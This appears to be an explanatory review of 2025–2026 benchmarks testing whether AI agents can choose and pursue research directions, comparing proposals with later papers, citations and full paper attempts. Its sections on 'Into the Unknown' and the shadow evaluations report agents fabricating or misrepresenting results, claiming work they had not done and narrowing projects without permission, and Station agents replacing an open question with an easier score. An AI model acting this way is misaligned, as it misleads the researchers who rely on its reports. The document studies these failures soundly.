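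These results also limit how far disagreement can be explained as noise. The reviewers overrated the AI ideas much more than the human ones, so their errors did not cancel out. Ten times as many reviewers would have given a more precise estimate of an advantage that disappeared when people carried out the ideas. The design scores in SnyderBench could have the same problem, because a natural experiment can look convincing in a summary and fail when a researcher finds that the records are missing or that the event affected too few people.

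The size of the fall may not apply to current models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is more than two years old, all the ideas were about prompting, and newer models may be better at anticipating what will go wrong. Still, a rating of an unexecuted proposal is a forecast, and forecasts about human and AI proposals can be wrong by different amounts. Among the ideas that Si and colleagues had people carry out, scores before and after execution were mostly only weakly correlated, and the AI ideas rated most exciting before execution tended to be rated less exciting than the others afterward.

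Execution is also an imperfect standard. A good idea can fail when the person executing it has only 100 hours and little experience of the topic, and the final scores are still reviewers' opinions. These scores are also a much better measure of whether a method worked than of whether its question was worth asking. Si and colleagues chose the seven topics, so even the humans who proposed ideas were largely answering questions that someone else had set.

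## Comparing proposals with what researchers later publish

Researchers carry out thousands of projects every month, and a benchmark can use their work as its reference standard instead of paying people to carry out proposals, which is expensive. The designer picks a date and gives a model only the literature from before it. The model either proposes new research or ranks directions that others have proposed. Papers from after the date show which directions researchers took, and their citations show how much attention each one received.

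*HindSight* (Jiang, 2026) scored 200 ideas about AI by comparing them with papers published later. One language model wrote all the ideas, half after searching papers from before June 2023 and half from a topic name alone. An idea that closely resembled a paper from the next 30 months earned up to 1 point, depending on the paper's citations and whether it appeared at a leading conference. An idea that resembled none of these papers earned 0. Ideas based on a literature search averaged 0.297, and the others averaged 0.119. A second language model, which read only the ideas, rated the two groups almost equally (7.44 and 7.40 out of 10).

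Even when the literature given to a model stops at a cutoff date, its training data may include later papers. Jiang's model had training data up to December 2023, which may have included some of the papers it was supposed to anticipate. Both groups of ideas had this advantage, so it affects the comparison between them less than it affects their scores.

### How IdeaTaste compares agents with a research community

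*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) extended the method from single ideas to whole populations of agents. It covered four research areas: machine-learning systems, code generation, world models (which predict how an environment will change) and automated research. In each area, the agents could search between 30,000 and 95,000 papers from 2025 or earlier. The reference standard was the 11,566 papers that researchers in these areas released between January and August 2026.

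Six models wrote more than 90,000 proposals under four set-ups. In the least restricted set-up, the agent received only the definition of its area. In the other three, it received an assigned topic, a list of the area's most common tasks and methods, or an assigned topic and access to other agents' proposals. Zhong and colleagues then compared the citations and ideas in the proposals with those in the 2026 papers.

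For citations they used Jaccard similarity:

Jaccard similarity = (number of papers both cite) / (number of papers at least one cites)

Zhong and colleagues measure the similarity between a proposal and a 2026 paper by dividing the number of earlier papers both cite by the number that at least one of them cites. If the proposal cites four papers, the 2026 paper cites six, and two appear on both lists, the similarity is 2/8 = 0.25. They find the closest 2026 paper for each proposal and average the similarities, then find the closest proposal for each 2026 paper and average those. The score is the harmonic mean of the two averages, so it is low if either average is low. If every proposal cited exactly the same papers as a single 2026 paper, the first average would be 1, but the second might be 0.02, which would give a score of 2 × 1 × 0.02 / 1.02 ≈ 0.04.

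For ideas, a language model summarises every proposal and paper in five slots: type of contribution, problem, motivation, proposed approach and research plan. Software retrieves the five proposals most similar to each 2026 paper, and another model decides, slot by slot, whether any of them agrees with the paper. Agreement on a slot counts for more if it is rare. The weight is −log₂ p, where p is the share of 2026 papers that agree on that slot with another 2026 paper. These are the figures for machine-learning systems, with agents in the freest set-up:

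| Slot | Weight | Matched by another 2026 paper | Matched by Llama 4 Scout | Matched by DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | 1.8 | 28.3% | 7.1% | 1.0% |
| Motivation | 1.2 | 42.6% | 17.6% | 1.1% |
| Approach | 4.6 | 4.0% | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Research plan | 3.8 | 7.2% | 1.5% | 0.1% |

The type of contribution has almost no weight because nearly all papers match on it. The approach and the research plan together make up nearly three quarters of the weight, so the score depends much more on how an agent would study a problem than on which problem it picks.

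### Problems, approaches and assigned topics

The 2026 papers do not match one another closely, so Zhong and colleagues use the similarity among these papers as the human level. On average, the agents reached about 26% of this level on citations and 18% on ideas. No population reached half of it on either measure. Enlarging some of the populations to match the number of human papers, up to 17 times their original size, still left a large gap. Memory of the 2026 papers did not help either. The two models trained before 2026 reached 26% of the human level on ideas, while the four newer ones, which may have seen some of the papers, reached 14%.

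The human level is a demanding comparison because people writing in mid-2026 could read papers from earlier that year and the agents could not. The six models include smaller, cheaper ones, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, but none of the most capable models available in late 2026. Stronger models might do better, though among these six the newer ones did worse on ideas.

The agents' proposals matched the problems and motivations of later papers far more often than the approaches. For example, a 2026 paper dealt with language models that are too large for a device's memory and have to keep fetching components from slow storage. The paper's solution was to train the model to reuse the components already in memory. One AI proposal took the same approach. Another left the model unchanged and predicted which components it would need, so that the device could fetch them early.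 This proposal matched the paper's problem and motivation but not its approach.

Zhong and colleagues conclude that agents have more trouble deciding how to pursue a problem than knowing what to work on. The evidence is weaker than the raw percentages suggest, because human papers rarely match one another on approaches either. In the table, Llama 4 Scout reaches 25% of the human level on problems and 20% on approaches, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash reaches 4% and 6%. In the other three areas, DeepSeek fell further behind on approaches than on problems, but it also missed most of the problems that people worked on.

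Zhong and colleagues also labelled the tasks in DeepSeek's proposals on automated research. When the agents had assigned topics and could see one another's work, about 95% of the task labels on human papers were for tasks that also appeared in the proposals. The figure was 77% with assigned topics alone and about 50% when the agents chose freely. Much of this coverage therefore came from the topics the designers assigned, so the result shows that agents can write proposals across most of a field without showing that they would choose to cover that much of it themselves.

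### Following the crowd

With a score like this, a good direction that nobody took scores no higher than a useless one, and a poor direction that many people took scores well. Jiang calls this conformity bias. *Sci-Reasoning* (2026), which tests whether models can reconstruct the ideas of conference papers from the work behind them, notes that the same earlier papers can lead to several valid directions, so an idea that matches nothing may still be good. Zhong and colleagues accept that matching doesn't measure merit. They use "research taste" descriptively, to mean how well agents anticipate a community's choices.

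To test whether unmatched proposals were overlooked opportunities, eleven reviewers assessed 96 AI proposals and 96 papers from 2026 without knowing which were which. Each document received two reviews. Half of the proposals shared an idea or at least a problem with a 2026 paper, and half matched none. The papers were split in the same way.

| Average score out of 100 | Matched AI proposals | Unmatched AI proposals | Matched papers | Unmatched papers |
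|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall rating | 39 | 38 | 50 | 49 |
| Feasibility | 66 | 61 | 74 | 76 |
| Expected success | 54 | 47 | 69 | 72 |

The unmatched proposals did worst on feasibility and expected success, which is evidence that agents are not mostly proposing good research that people have missed. Reviewers guessed that 86% of the proposals were AI-generated and may have marked them down for it. But they guessed this equally often for matched and unmatched proposals, so it does not explain the difference in their scores.

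This answers only part of the objection. The overall ratings of matched and unmatched proposals were almost the same, and with 48 documents in each group, differences of a few points could be due to chance. Expected success is also a forecast, and forecasts of this kind proved unreliable when Si and colleagues had people carry out the ideas. The reviewers belong to the same research community as the people who wrote the papers, so they may share its blind spots. The average also reveals little about rare cases, since it would still be poor if 3 of the 48 unmatched proposals were major missed opportunities and the rest were poor.

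The six models also ranked differently on idea matching than on reviewers' overall ratings. Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas but received the lowest rating, 22.5 out of 100. DeepSeek-V4-Flash received the highest, 46.9, and was among the models that matched the fewest.

Jiang found that, among ideas written after a literature search, those the AI judge rated more novel tended to score lower against later papers (ρ = −0.29). Jiang concludes that language models overrate ideas that merely sound novel. That may be true, but the score rewards conformity and would produce some of this correlation by itself, because an idea unlike anything people later published gets no credit.

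### Predicting citations

A benchmark can instead measure importance by how much attention research received, and ask models to pick the winners. *TastyBench* uses citation velocity, the rate at which a paper gains citations:

citations(t) = a + bt

The benchmark ranks 38 papers about using reinforcement learning to improve language models' reasoning, all from early 2024, by how fast they gained citations in their first 15 months. A model reads descriptions of two papers' core ideas, without the results, and picks the project a researcher should pursue. Its choices across many pairs produce a ranking, and its score is the correlation between that ranking and the citation ranking.

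Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 all did poorly, even when the prompt told them that only citation velocity mattered. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached a correlation of 0.525 when given each paper's full introduction and methods, which often reveal how well the research went. The test's creators conclude that the models' taste was not superhuman, but they decline to call it subhuman because no people took the test.

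These models date from 2025, and nobody had trained them for the task. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) describes a model trained on pairs of papers to pick the one with more community approval, measured by signals such as citations. This model beat strong general-purpose models, including on papers from later years and from fields absent from its training. Models can therefore learn something about what a research community will reward, though this is taste only if the community rewards the right things.

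### Predicting which directions will grow

*ForeSci* (Tian, Yin and colleagues, 2026) measures importance by later developments in a field instead of citations to a paper. It has 500 tasks from four areas of AI. In a quarter of them, the agent must predict which of several directions will gain momentum over the following months. In the others, it must identify a bottleneck and what removing it would make possible, rank research options for a team, or choose a suitable conference for a project. The agent can search only papers from before a cutoff in late 2025, except in some conference tasks with later deadlines. The answer key draws on papers up to March 2026. Language models drafted the answers, and human experts revised them.

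Tian and colleagues tested four models, each on its own and inside three research agents. On a scale from 0 to 1, the agents' answers scored only 0.022 higher than the plain models' answers for agreement with later developments. They scored 0.050 higher for persuasiveness, as estimated by a system trained on human ratings. Across all answers, persuasiveness had almost no correlation with agreement with later developments (0.09). An agent that reads more papers can therefore argue more persuasively for a research direction without being better at choosing one.

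In one planning task, an agent ranked the evaluation of embodied AI (systems such as robots that act in the physical world) last because the tools for it were immature. The answer key ranked it first. The agent may have misjudged the tools, or the field may have moved too early, but the ranking counts as an error in either case. The second explanation is possible because, by Hamming's standard, a problem is not yet important if there is no reasonable way to attack it.

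ForeSci also gives the agent less freedom to choose a research direction than its name suggests. Choosing a conference does not set that direction, and in the momentum and planning tasks the agent picks from a prewritten list.

### Attention as a stand-in for value

Citations carry information about value, because they usually mean that somebody found a paper worth mentioning, and they are available for millions of papers. *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact* (2026) calls them an imperfect but scalable signal of how strongly later work takes up a contribution. Unlike scores on the engineering benchmarks, a score based on later publications can fall when an agent picks an abandoned question, because few later papers will resemble the proposal.

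Comparing proposals with later papers does not penalize a poor choice of direction that many researchers share. If hundreds of researchers are working on a method that will turn out to be useless, a proposal to join them will match many papers and may attract many citations. A careful early study showing that the method fails on small models could save years of work by leading everyone to move on, but it could still receive few citations because nobody would be left working on the method to cite it. Tools and benchmarks have an advantage in citation counts because people cite them whenever they use them.

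Citations also depend on factors other than the choice of question. *TastyBench* raises the concern that it may be measuring researchers' prestige or access to computing power. Its sample also contains only papers with at least 20 citations, so it cannot show whether a model recognises an unproductive direction.

A paper's subject seems to be a weak predictor of its citations. Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, predicted each human paper's citations from the average of the 20 papers most similar to it, and the correlation was only 0.155. Two papers on almost the same question often receive very different amounts of attention. This is a problem for any score that, like Jiang's, gives an unwritten idea credit for the citations of similar papers.

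Much of the work published in early 2026 must have begun in 2025, so IdeaTaste partly tests whether agents can guess what researchers were already doing. ForeSci's time horizon is mostly three to six months. Choosing a question that takes five years to prove worthwhile would look like a mistake on either benchmark.

### Do research agents narrow exploration?

Tang and Yang used the same kind of comparison to study the range of ideas that agents produce. They combined five agent designs with five language models and generated 219,655 ideas in 155 research areas, from pancreatic cancer to offshore wind power. Each idea started from five related papers, and every design included a request for novelty. Tang and Yang converted the ideas and papers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then measured the distances between these lists.

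| Measure | AI ideas | Human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance between ideas in the same area | 0.554 | 0.599 |
| Average distance from the starting papers | 0.322 | 0.410 |
| Share of the next year's most common keywords covered | 28.5% | 36.5% |

The AI ideas were more similar to one another than human papers were in 11 of 12 broad fields, with mathematics the exception. They also stayed closer to their starting papers. Only 10.5% contained a research question that was not in the five starting papers, while 90.4% contained a new method. Kanke's agents also seldom opened a new direction.

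Some of these gaps may be smaller than they look. The human papers in the second row are any that cited one of the starting papers, and researchers often cite papers that have little to do with their main question. Four of the five models are also fairly small, with 8 to 35 billion parameters. But the strongest model, GPT-5.4, had the narrowest range, with an average distance of 0.518 between its ideas, compared with 0.585 for the matching human papers. It was also the only model whose ideas lay near papers cited about as often as human follow-up work. One model doesn't establish a trend, but it shows that better individual ideas can occur with a narrower range.

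Using several models does not solve the problem, because ideas from different models in the same area were still closer together (0.570 apart on average) than two human papers.

### Why the spread of choices matters

Suppose ten agents each choose one of ten research directions. One direction has a 30% chance of success and each of the other nine has a 20% chance. If every agent picks the best direction, each has made the best individual choice, but the chance that any direction succeeds is only 30%. If each agent takes a different direction, the chance that at least one succeeds is

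1 − 0.7 × 0.8⁹ = 91%

This assumes that the directions succeed or fail independently and that extra agents on the same direction add nothing. A second team often does help, but the tenth usually helps much less than the first. A benchmark that scores each agent separately would give full marks to ten identical choices and mark down nine of ten varied ones.

Human researchers sometimes duplicate each other's work, but they differ in training, interests and stubbornness, so they rarely all make the same choice. A thousand agents running on the same model have the same preferences. In IdeaTaste, when DeepSeek's agents chose freely in automated research, building benchmarks made up 27% of their method labels, compared with 7% in human papers. Their ten most common tasks accounted for 94% of all task labels, compared with 44% in the human papers. Any one of those proposals might be sensible, but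 the problem is visible only in the whole set, so whoever steers a large group of agents has to consider how their choices fit together as well as how good each one is.

Diversity alone doesn't make proposals valuable, since random proposals would be very diverse. It is also fairly easy to increase. Zhong and colleagues measure it as the weighted percentage of each proposal's slots that no similar proposal shares. For the same DeepSeek agents, this rose from 23% to 56% when each was assigned a topic, and to 74% when they could also see one another's proposals, compared with 88% for human papers. The designers' software, not the agents, assigned the topics, in proportion to how often they appeared in earlier papers, with extra weight on recent years.

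## Taking an open question to a finished paper

An agent that only writes proposals never has to decide what to do when an experiment fails. Researchers often face that decision in real projects, and a test can include it only if the agent carries the work through to results. In 2026, several research groups gave agents a question or a field and asked for a finished paper.

### Shadow evaluations

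Kirgis and colleagues took the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but not yet public. An agent worked on each question without seeing the paper, and the paper's authors then reviewed the agent's work as they would a conference submission. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation. Its advantages are that the agent cannot look up the answer and that the reviewers have already spent months on the same question.

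One question was whether a language model's persona can be broken down into separate traits and controlled by changing the model's weights. The other was how to detect, without the correct answers, when a model for tabular data becomes less accurate on new data. The instructions included some background and the requirements for a solution, but did not specify a method.

The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, including a 24-hour extension, and $3,000 for model use, with separate credits for processors. They could search the web, delegate jobs to other agents and send drafts to AI reviewers. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the scaffold, extend the deadline and ask for a more readable rewrite.

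The agents did all the engineering without help, although nine of the eleven project collaborators who made a prediction beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors. They ran hundreds of experiments and repaired rented machines that kept crashing. But the reviewers rejected both papers, giving the one on traits 2 out of 6 and the one on the detector 1 out of 6.

Reviewers of both papers found the agents' initial hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early approaches. A test that ended with the proposal would therefore have made the agents look much more capable of research than they turned out to be.

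### How the projects went wrong

Kirgis and colleagues read the agents' logs and identified five failure modes: poor judgment about what makes research publishable, uncreative responses to design flaws, failure to abandon dead ends, poor awareness of time and money, and drift from instructions. The drift was partly carelessness, such as exceeding the page limit, but the other four mostly concern how the agents directed the research.

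Both agents gave up their most ambitious targets within ten hours. The agent working on traits had planned to compare three methods over about 42 hours, but stopped exploring after five because the first method showed some basic positive results. The agent working on the detector considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left before the original deadline. It then wrote a paper arguing that no detector of the kind requested could exist. One reviewer called this a "proof by example" fallacy, because a few failed attempts cannot rule out every other method.

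The agents based these rejections on small or artificial datasets, which makes a failed test weak evidence. Suppose an approach has a 50% chance of working, and a small test would detect a working approach only 30% of the time and wrongly approve a useless one 5% of the time. If the test fails, the chance that the approach works is still

(0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 42%

If a larger test detects a working approach 90% of the time, a failure would lower the chance that the approach works to about 10%. An agent that drops an idea after the small test has learned almost nothing about it. The agents began with their most ambitious ideas, so dropping ideas too easily left them with the weakest ones.

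The agents also handled criticism badly. Their own AI reviewer never accepted a draft, and it raised many of the objections human reviewers later made, such as that the traits were hand-picked. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, and they gave fundamental and minor objections about equal weight. The resulting papers accurately described their limits but had few findings left.

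Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, although they could check how much was left at any time. A researcher who has shown that a question is a dead end should stop, even with budget left. But one agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its reviewer had rejected the paper again.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detector project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold, to check whether the original scaffold had caused the poor results. This agent had the opposite budget problem and spent the full $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. It began scaling up a candidate solution only after most of the money was gone. It did find a real dataset whose data had changed over time or between settings, whereas the earlier agent had relied mostly on artificial changes. Its experiments were still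 too small, and it made no novel contribution.

### How far the two cases go

Two papers are too few to estimate how often agents fail at this kind of work. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own solutions. Bias probably doesn't explain the whole result, because the agents' AI reviewer made many of the same criticisms. That reviewer rejected everything, though, so nobody knows whether it would have recognised a good paper.

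The set-up may have caused some of the failures. The agents had to produce a paper and could not report that they had nothing worth publishing, which may have encouraged the argument that no detector could exist. The scaffold bug also forced 14 restarts in the detector project and five in the other, and the agent lost some of its working memory each time.

The interpretation is also open to dispute. Some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon begin runaway self-improvement, and they acknowledge that this could have influenced their design and their reading of the logs. They recruited collaborators with other views, who still disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity or had become locked into their early conclusions. This matters in practice because a better scaffold might fix the second problem by restarting with a fresh copy of the agent.

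Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) plan to repeat the evaluations regularly with more papers and newer models, according to their essay on the results, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol are no longer the strongest models available, so the two rejections are weak evidence about current agents. In a related test from October, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked recent models to discover a training technique as good as one in a paper the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of that technique's improvement. This test was less open-ended than the shadow evaluations because its agents had a performance gain to aim for.

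### Following a scientist's direction

In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on more projects. They recruited ten scientists, most of them current or former staff of US national laboratories, who proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to their own papers and stated what each would have to show to succeed. Some of the follow-ups involve beating an existing method. About half are exploratory, such as finding out how much hardware noise a quantum-computing method can tolerate, and require the agent to work out which experiment would answer the question.

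Nine agents each attempted every project, producing 135 papers. Each agent received the original paper, its code and data, the new direction and the full list of conditions. The agents had no time limit, and the testers restarted any agent that stopped early, up to five times. GPT-6 Astra then graded the papers on three groups of conditions: integrity, completeness and the scientist's criteria for success.

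No paper met all the conditions, and 114 failed the integrity check. The most common reasons were that the paper did not match its code (90 papers), that its numbers contradicted the recorded results (85), and that it claimed work the agent had not done (68). These are the results for the three best agents, out of 15 papers each:

| Agent | Integrity: all items met | Integrity: 90% met | Complete: all items met | Complete: 90% met | Success criteria: all met | Success criteria: 90% met |
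|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 13 | 1 | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 9 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

The result of zero depends heavily on the rule that a paper must meet every condition. GPT-6 Astra met 84% of the items on completeness and success. If a project had 20 such items and they were independent, an agent with that success rate would meet all of them only about 3% of the time (0.84²⁰). Of the 135 papers, 128 failed at least partly because they lacked adequate files or records, such as a plan timestamped before the experiments. But 83 papers also missed the scientific targets, and a more lenient rule on records would not fix that.

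GPT-6 Astra graded its own papers as well as the other agents', so favouritism may explain part of its lead. The integrity results also look worse than those from the shadow evaluations. All 15 papers by Claude Opus 4.8 failed the integrity check here, whereas Kirgis and colleagues found no misreported results in the same model's final papers. But they had specifically told the main agent to double-check its helpers' work, and it caught five cases of invented or misrepresented results. Lee and colleagues also fail a paper for a single mismatch with its code.

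The logs contain problems similar to those in the shadow evaluations. Lee and colleagues inspected 64 runs. In 58, the agent checked its own work too leniently, and in 34 it noticed it had missed a requirement but wrote this down instead of fixing it. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol found that its method missed a data-efficiency target and did worse than the baseline on all three materials used to test whether the method generalised. It tried many times to improve the method, then wrote the paper around these results instead of trying a different approach.

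In 21 runs the agent narrowed the project without permission, by running fewer experiments or choosing an easier comparison. Lee and colleagues count this as a failure to carry out the direction, though they accept that it can be reasonable in research. A human scientist who finds midway that half the plan is pointless should cut that half, but an agent that did so in this benchmark would lose points, just as an agent in ARE-bench would for abandoning the researcher's method.

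### Redirecting a project and choosing one

In the shadow evaluations and *Into the Unknown*, people give the agent its question or direction. The agent must change its approach when one fails, but it cannot switch to a better project. These tests therefore measure how well an agent adjusts its work within a project, not how well it chooses one. If the scientist's direction were worthless, no score in *Into the Unknown* would change. Reviewers in a shadow evaluation can mark a paper down for lack of significance, but they chose the question themselves.

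*Beyond fabrication* (2026), a later analysis of the 135 papers, lists formulating a direction among the agent's tasks, although the instructions already contain the scientist's direction. Lee and colleagues supplied that direction deliberately. They point out that when an agent chooses its own question and writes a weak paper, the cause may be a poor idea, poor execution or both.

Failure on these tests is still relevant to whether agents could direct their own research. An agent that abandons good approaches after small tests, or keeps a bad one after ten rejections, would do the same on a question it had chosen itself. Success would be weaker evidence, because an agent could become very good at rescuing projects that other people had judged worthwhile without knowing which ones to start.

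### An AI system with its own hypotheses

The best-known system that comes up with its own research ideas is the AI Scientist-v2, from the Tokyo company Sakana AI. *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) describes how the system first writes ideas in about as much detail as a grant proposal and searches the literature to check whether they are new. The system then writes the code, runs experiments along several branches at once, and writes the paper. An earlier version could only modify code that people had written for each topic.

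People still supplied the topic and picked the most promising papers to submit, according to The Decoder's *AI generated paper passes peer review before planned withdrawal*. The system's designers also decided when each of a project's four phases ends. The system builds a working prototype, tunes it, runs the main experiments, and then removes components to see which ones matter. The last two phases end when the computing budget runs out. The system chooses a hypothesis and the experiments to test it, but no phase ends with a decision about whether the question is still worth pursuing.

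Yamada and colleagues submitted three papers to a workshop at ICLR, another leading machine-learning conference. One received an average score of 6.33, roughly in the top 45% of submissions. It would have been accepted if the organisers and Sakana had not agreed in advance to withdraw it. The paper tested whether an extra penalty during training helps neural networks handle new combinations of familiar elements, and found that it did not. The reviewers valued the clear report of a negative result but complained that the paper did not properly explain why anyone would expect the method to work, which is a criticism of the system's choice of what to test.

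### What acceptance is worth

Acceptance by a workshop is a fairly low bar. The Decoder puts typical acceptance rates at 60–70% for workshops and 20–30% for main conferences. Sakana itself judged that none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference.

Even a main conference's decisions are noisy. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees independently review the same papers. According to Kirgis and colleagues' summary, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had run again. Both figures are possible because most submissions are rejected. For example, if each committee accepts 24 of 100 papers and they disagree on 24, the second committee rejects 12 of the 24 papers that the first accepts.

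Unreported rejections make acceptance weaker evidence still. AI-written papers are cheap, so a developer can submit many and publicise only the successes. If each paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, the chance that at least one of 20 gets in is

1 − 0.9²⁰ = 88%

A single announced acceptance could come from a system that fails nine times out of ten. Yamada and colleagues reported all three of their submissions, one of which was accepted. But people had selected those three, so one in three is not the rate at which the system produces acceptable papers.

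### Papers from nothing but a field

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, gave agents more freedom and reported every paper the agents wrote. In their set-up, ResearchArena, an agent receives the name of a field in computer science, such as compiler optimisation or computer vision, and short guidelines on how to do research. It chooses the question, runs the experiments and writes the paper. The researchers tested three commercial coding agents: Claude Code (running Opus 4.6), OpenAI's Codex (GPT-5.4) and Moonshot's Kimi Code (K2.5). Each agent made three attempts in each of 13 fields, producing 117 papers in total for about $9 each.

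An AI reviewer that read only the finished papers gave Claude Code's papers an average score of 5.45 out of 10, compared with 5.59 for human papers that ICLR had accepted and 5.34 for ones it had rejected. These scores are weak evidence that the agent came close to the human standard, because the reviewer could barely tell good papers from bad ones. It scored the accepted papers only 0.25 points higher than the rejected ones, while human reviewers had scored them 1.52 points higher. Other AI reviewers, which could also inspect the code and logs, gave the agents lower scores. Zhang and colleagues then checked the papers by hand for false claims and inadequate experiments.

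| Agent | AI score, paper only | AI score, with code and logs | Paper did not match its records | Too few experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 5.45 | 4.60 | 31% | 26% |
| Codex | 4.93 | 4.51 | 5% | 41% |
| Kimi Code | 4.24 | 3.38 | 77% | 82% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that none of the 117 papers would meet the standard of a leading conference. This is mainly a judgment of execution. They inspected the papers themselves for integrity but not for novelty, which they considered too subjective, so only AI reviewers judged whether the questions were interesting. ResearchArena lets agents choose a question but provides little evidence about how well they choose.

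The agents' papers do provide evidence of what they choose to study. Codex wrote empirical studies 87% of the time, Kimi Code proposed new methods 79% of the time, and Claude Code split its papers evenly between the two. All three had the same fields and guidelines, so they seem to have stable preferences about the kind of question to ask. These preferences affected how projects ended. Kimi Code planned 13 experiments per project on average and often failed to carry out its plans. Codex planned about six, and many of its papers were pilot studies with too little evidence to settle anything. Choosing a project includes judging how much one can finish, and both agents often misjudged this, Kimi Code by planning too much and Codex by planning too little.

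### Making agents stick to a direction

If agents give up on good ideas too early, one remedy is to stop them from changing direction. Du and Chung tried this in Station, the environment they describe in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* Six agents running on three models choose their own directions, run experiments and publish papers for one another to read. A supervising agent makes each of them commit to a direction for a fixed period and allows changes only in exceptional cases. The agents must also pause regularly to consider whether human researchers would find their work important.

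Station's agents do not choose their topic. In the main test, they received the research questions of three recent ICLR papers, such as whether an AI that plays a box-pushing game forms internal plans. Du and Chung withheld the papers' findings, turned off web access and had GPT-5.5 count how many of the findings the agents rediscovered. A human expert's blind assessment largely agreed with GPT-5.5's. Station recovered 62.7% of the findings on average, compared with 15.4% for a multi-agent version of Codex and at most 20.6% for the AI Scientist-v2.

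Some of the models may have seen the oldest of the three papers in training. But the same models recovered no more than about 19% of its findings in the AI Scientist-v2, so memory does not explain Station's lead. Removing both the supervisor and the regular pauses reduced Station's recovery of the same findings from 75.8% to 57.9%. The size of the effect is uncertain because each version had only three runs, but the drop suggests that some of the failures in the shadow evaluations come from habits that a better environment can correct.

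The test favours persistence, however. All three questions had already led to papers that ICLR selected for oral presentation, so there was always something to find. An agent that can't change course will do well on such questions but badly on a dead end. The supervisor's rule also replaces a judgment that a researcher would have to make about whether a direction deserves more time.

Agents get no credit for a valuable finding that the original paper lacks. Du and Chung therefore asked an author of the paper on internal plans to rate 24 of the agents' proposals that did not overlap with its findings. The author gave 75% of them 1 or 2 out of 5, mostly because they focused on minor details. This is one person's opinion, and someone who has written a paper on a question may undervalue other ways of approaching it. A larger comparison, *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research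 Decisions in AI?* (2026), reports that across 456 attempts based on 152 ICLR papers, agents often failed to arrive at the researchers' key decisions. A different decision is not necessarily worse, so the low ratings are more direct evidence of poor judgment.

Du and Chung also gave Station two questions with no paper to rediscover. One was about how a language model can pass a preference to another through unrelated data. The agents working on it found patterns that human researchers reported independently at around the same time, and a way to restore the effect where it had failed. Du and Chung chose these results from the agents' output after checking which ones looked promising, so people still decided what was worth reporting.

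Station did worst on the question of how neural networks represent and forget information over time, where it recovered 41.9% of the findings. The original paper explains how forgetting works. Without being asked to, the agents often replaced this part of the open question with the task of making the networks remember more, which was easier because they could measure their progress with a performance score.

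## Whether execution scores support conclusions about steering

In Station, agents turned an open question about how forgetting works into a score they could raise. Most of the evidence about research agents consists of such scores, so anyone asking whether agents could steer research has to infer the answer from how well they execute tasks. Some people expect steering and execution to improve together because both depend on general capability. Others think choosing a problem is the same skill as choosing an experiment, only on a larger scale. A third argument is that agents who can try everything hardly need to choose.

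### Do the two abilities rise together?

More capable models tend to do better on almost every test. Epoch AI's capability index relies on this pattern to merge many benchmarks into one scale. In TasteVal, models that scored higher on the index also chose experiments more efficiently. The ability to choose problems probably improves with general progress too.

A correlation between execution and judgment across models shows only which of two models probably has better judgment, not whether that judgment is any good. For example, four successive models might score 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% on execution, and 10%, 12%, 14% and 16% on choosing problems. The two sets of scores correlate perfectly, yet the last model executes well and still chooses problems badly. Estimating a model's judgment from its execution score also requires knowing how fast judgment rises with execution, which few tests measure.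 Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, point out that current benchmarks mainly cover software engineering and neglect other parts of research, such as generating and prioritising ideas.

Judgment may also improve more slowly because reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, works best when a program can check success automatically. Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review report credits the method with gains in coding and mathematics, and says it is harder to apply to tasks such as choosing a new research direction. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, but warns that this may not extend to work that is harder to verify. A fourth measure did not show the same acceleration, although it had too little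 early data to rule one out.

A good record of execution is decent evidence of judgment in a person, because someone who has run experiments for ten years has usually also had to choose some of them and deal with the results. A model can practise on checkable exercises without ever having chosen one, so its execution scores are weaker evidence of judgment.

METR's November 2026 update included tasks that involve judgment more directly. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. In another, models scored philosophical arguments. Newsroom America, relaying MIT Technology Review's account, reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful and that the models were worse than people at scoring the arguments. But on coding and optimisation, Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested.

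Designing an evaluation gives better evidence about an agent's ability to choose a research direction than scoring philosophical arguments does. The designer has to decide what is worth measuring as well as how to measure it, which is fairly close to choosing a research question. An evaluation of something nobody needs to know would score badly, provided METR's staff recognised the problem. Scoring philosophical arguments also requires judgment, but someone else has picked the arguments, and a perceptive critic can still have poor ideas about what to work on.

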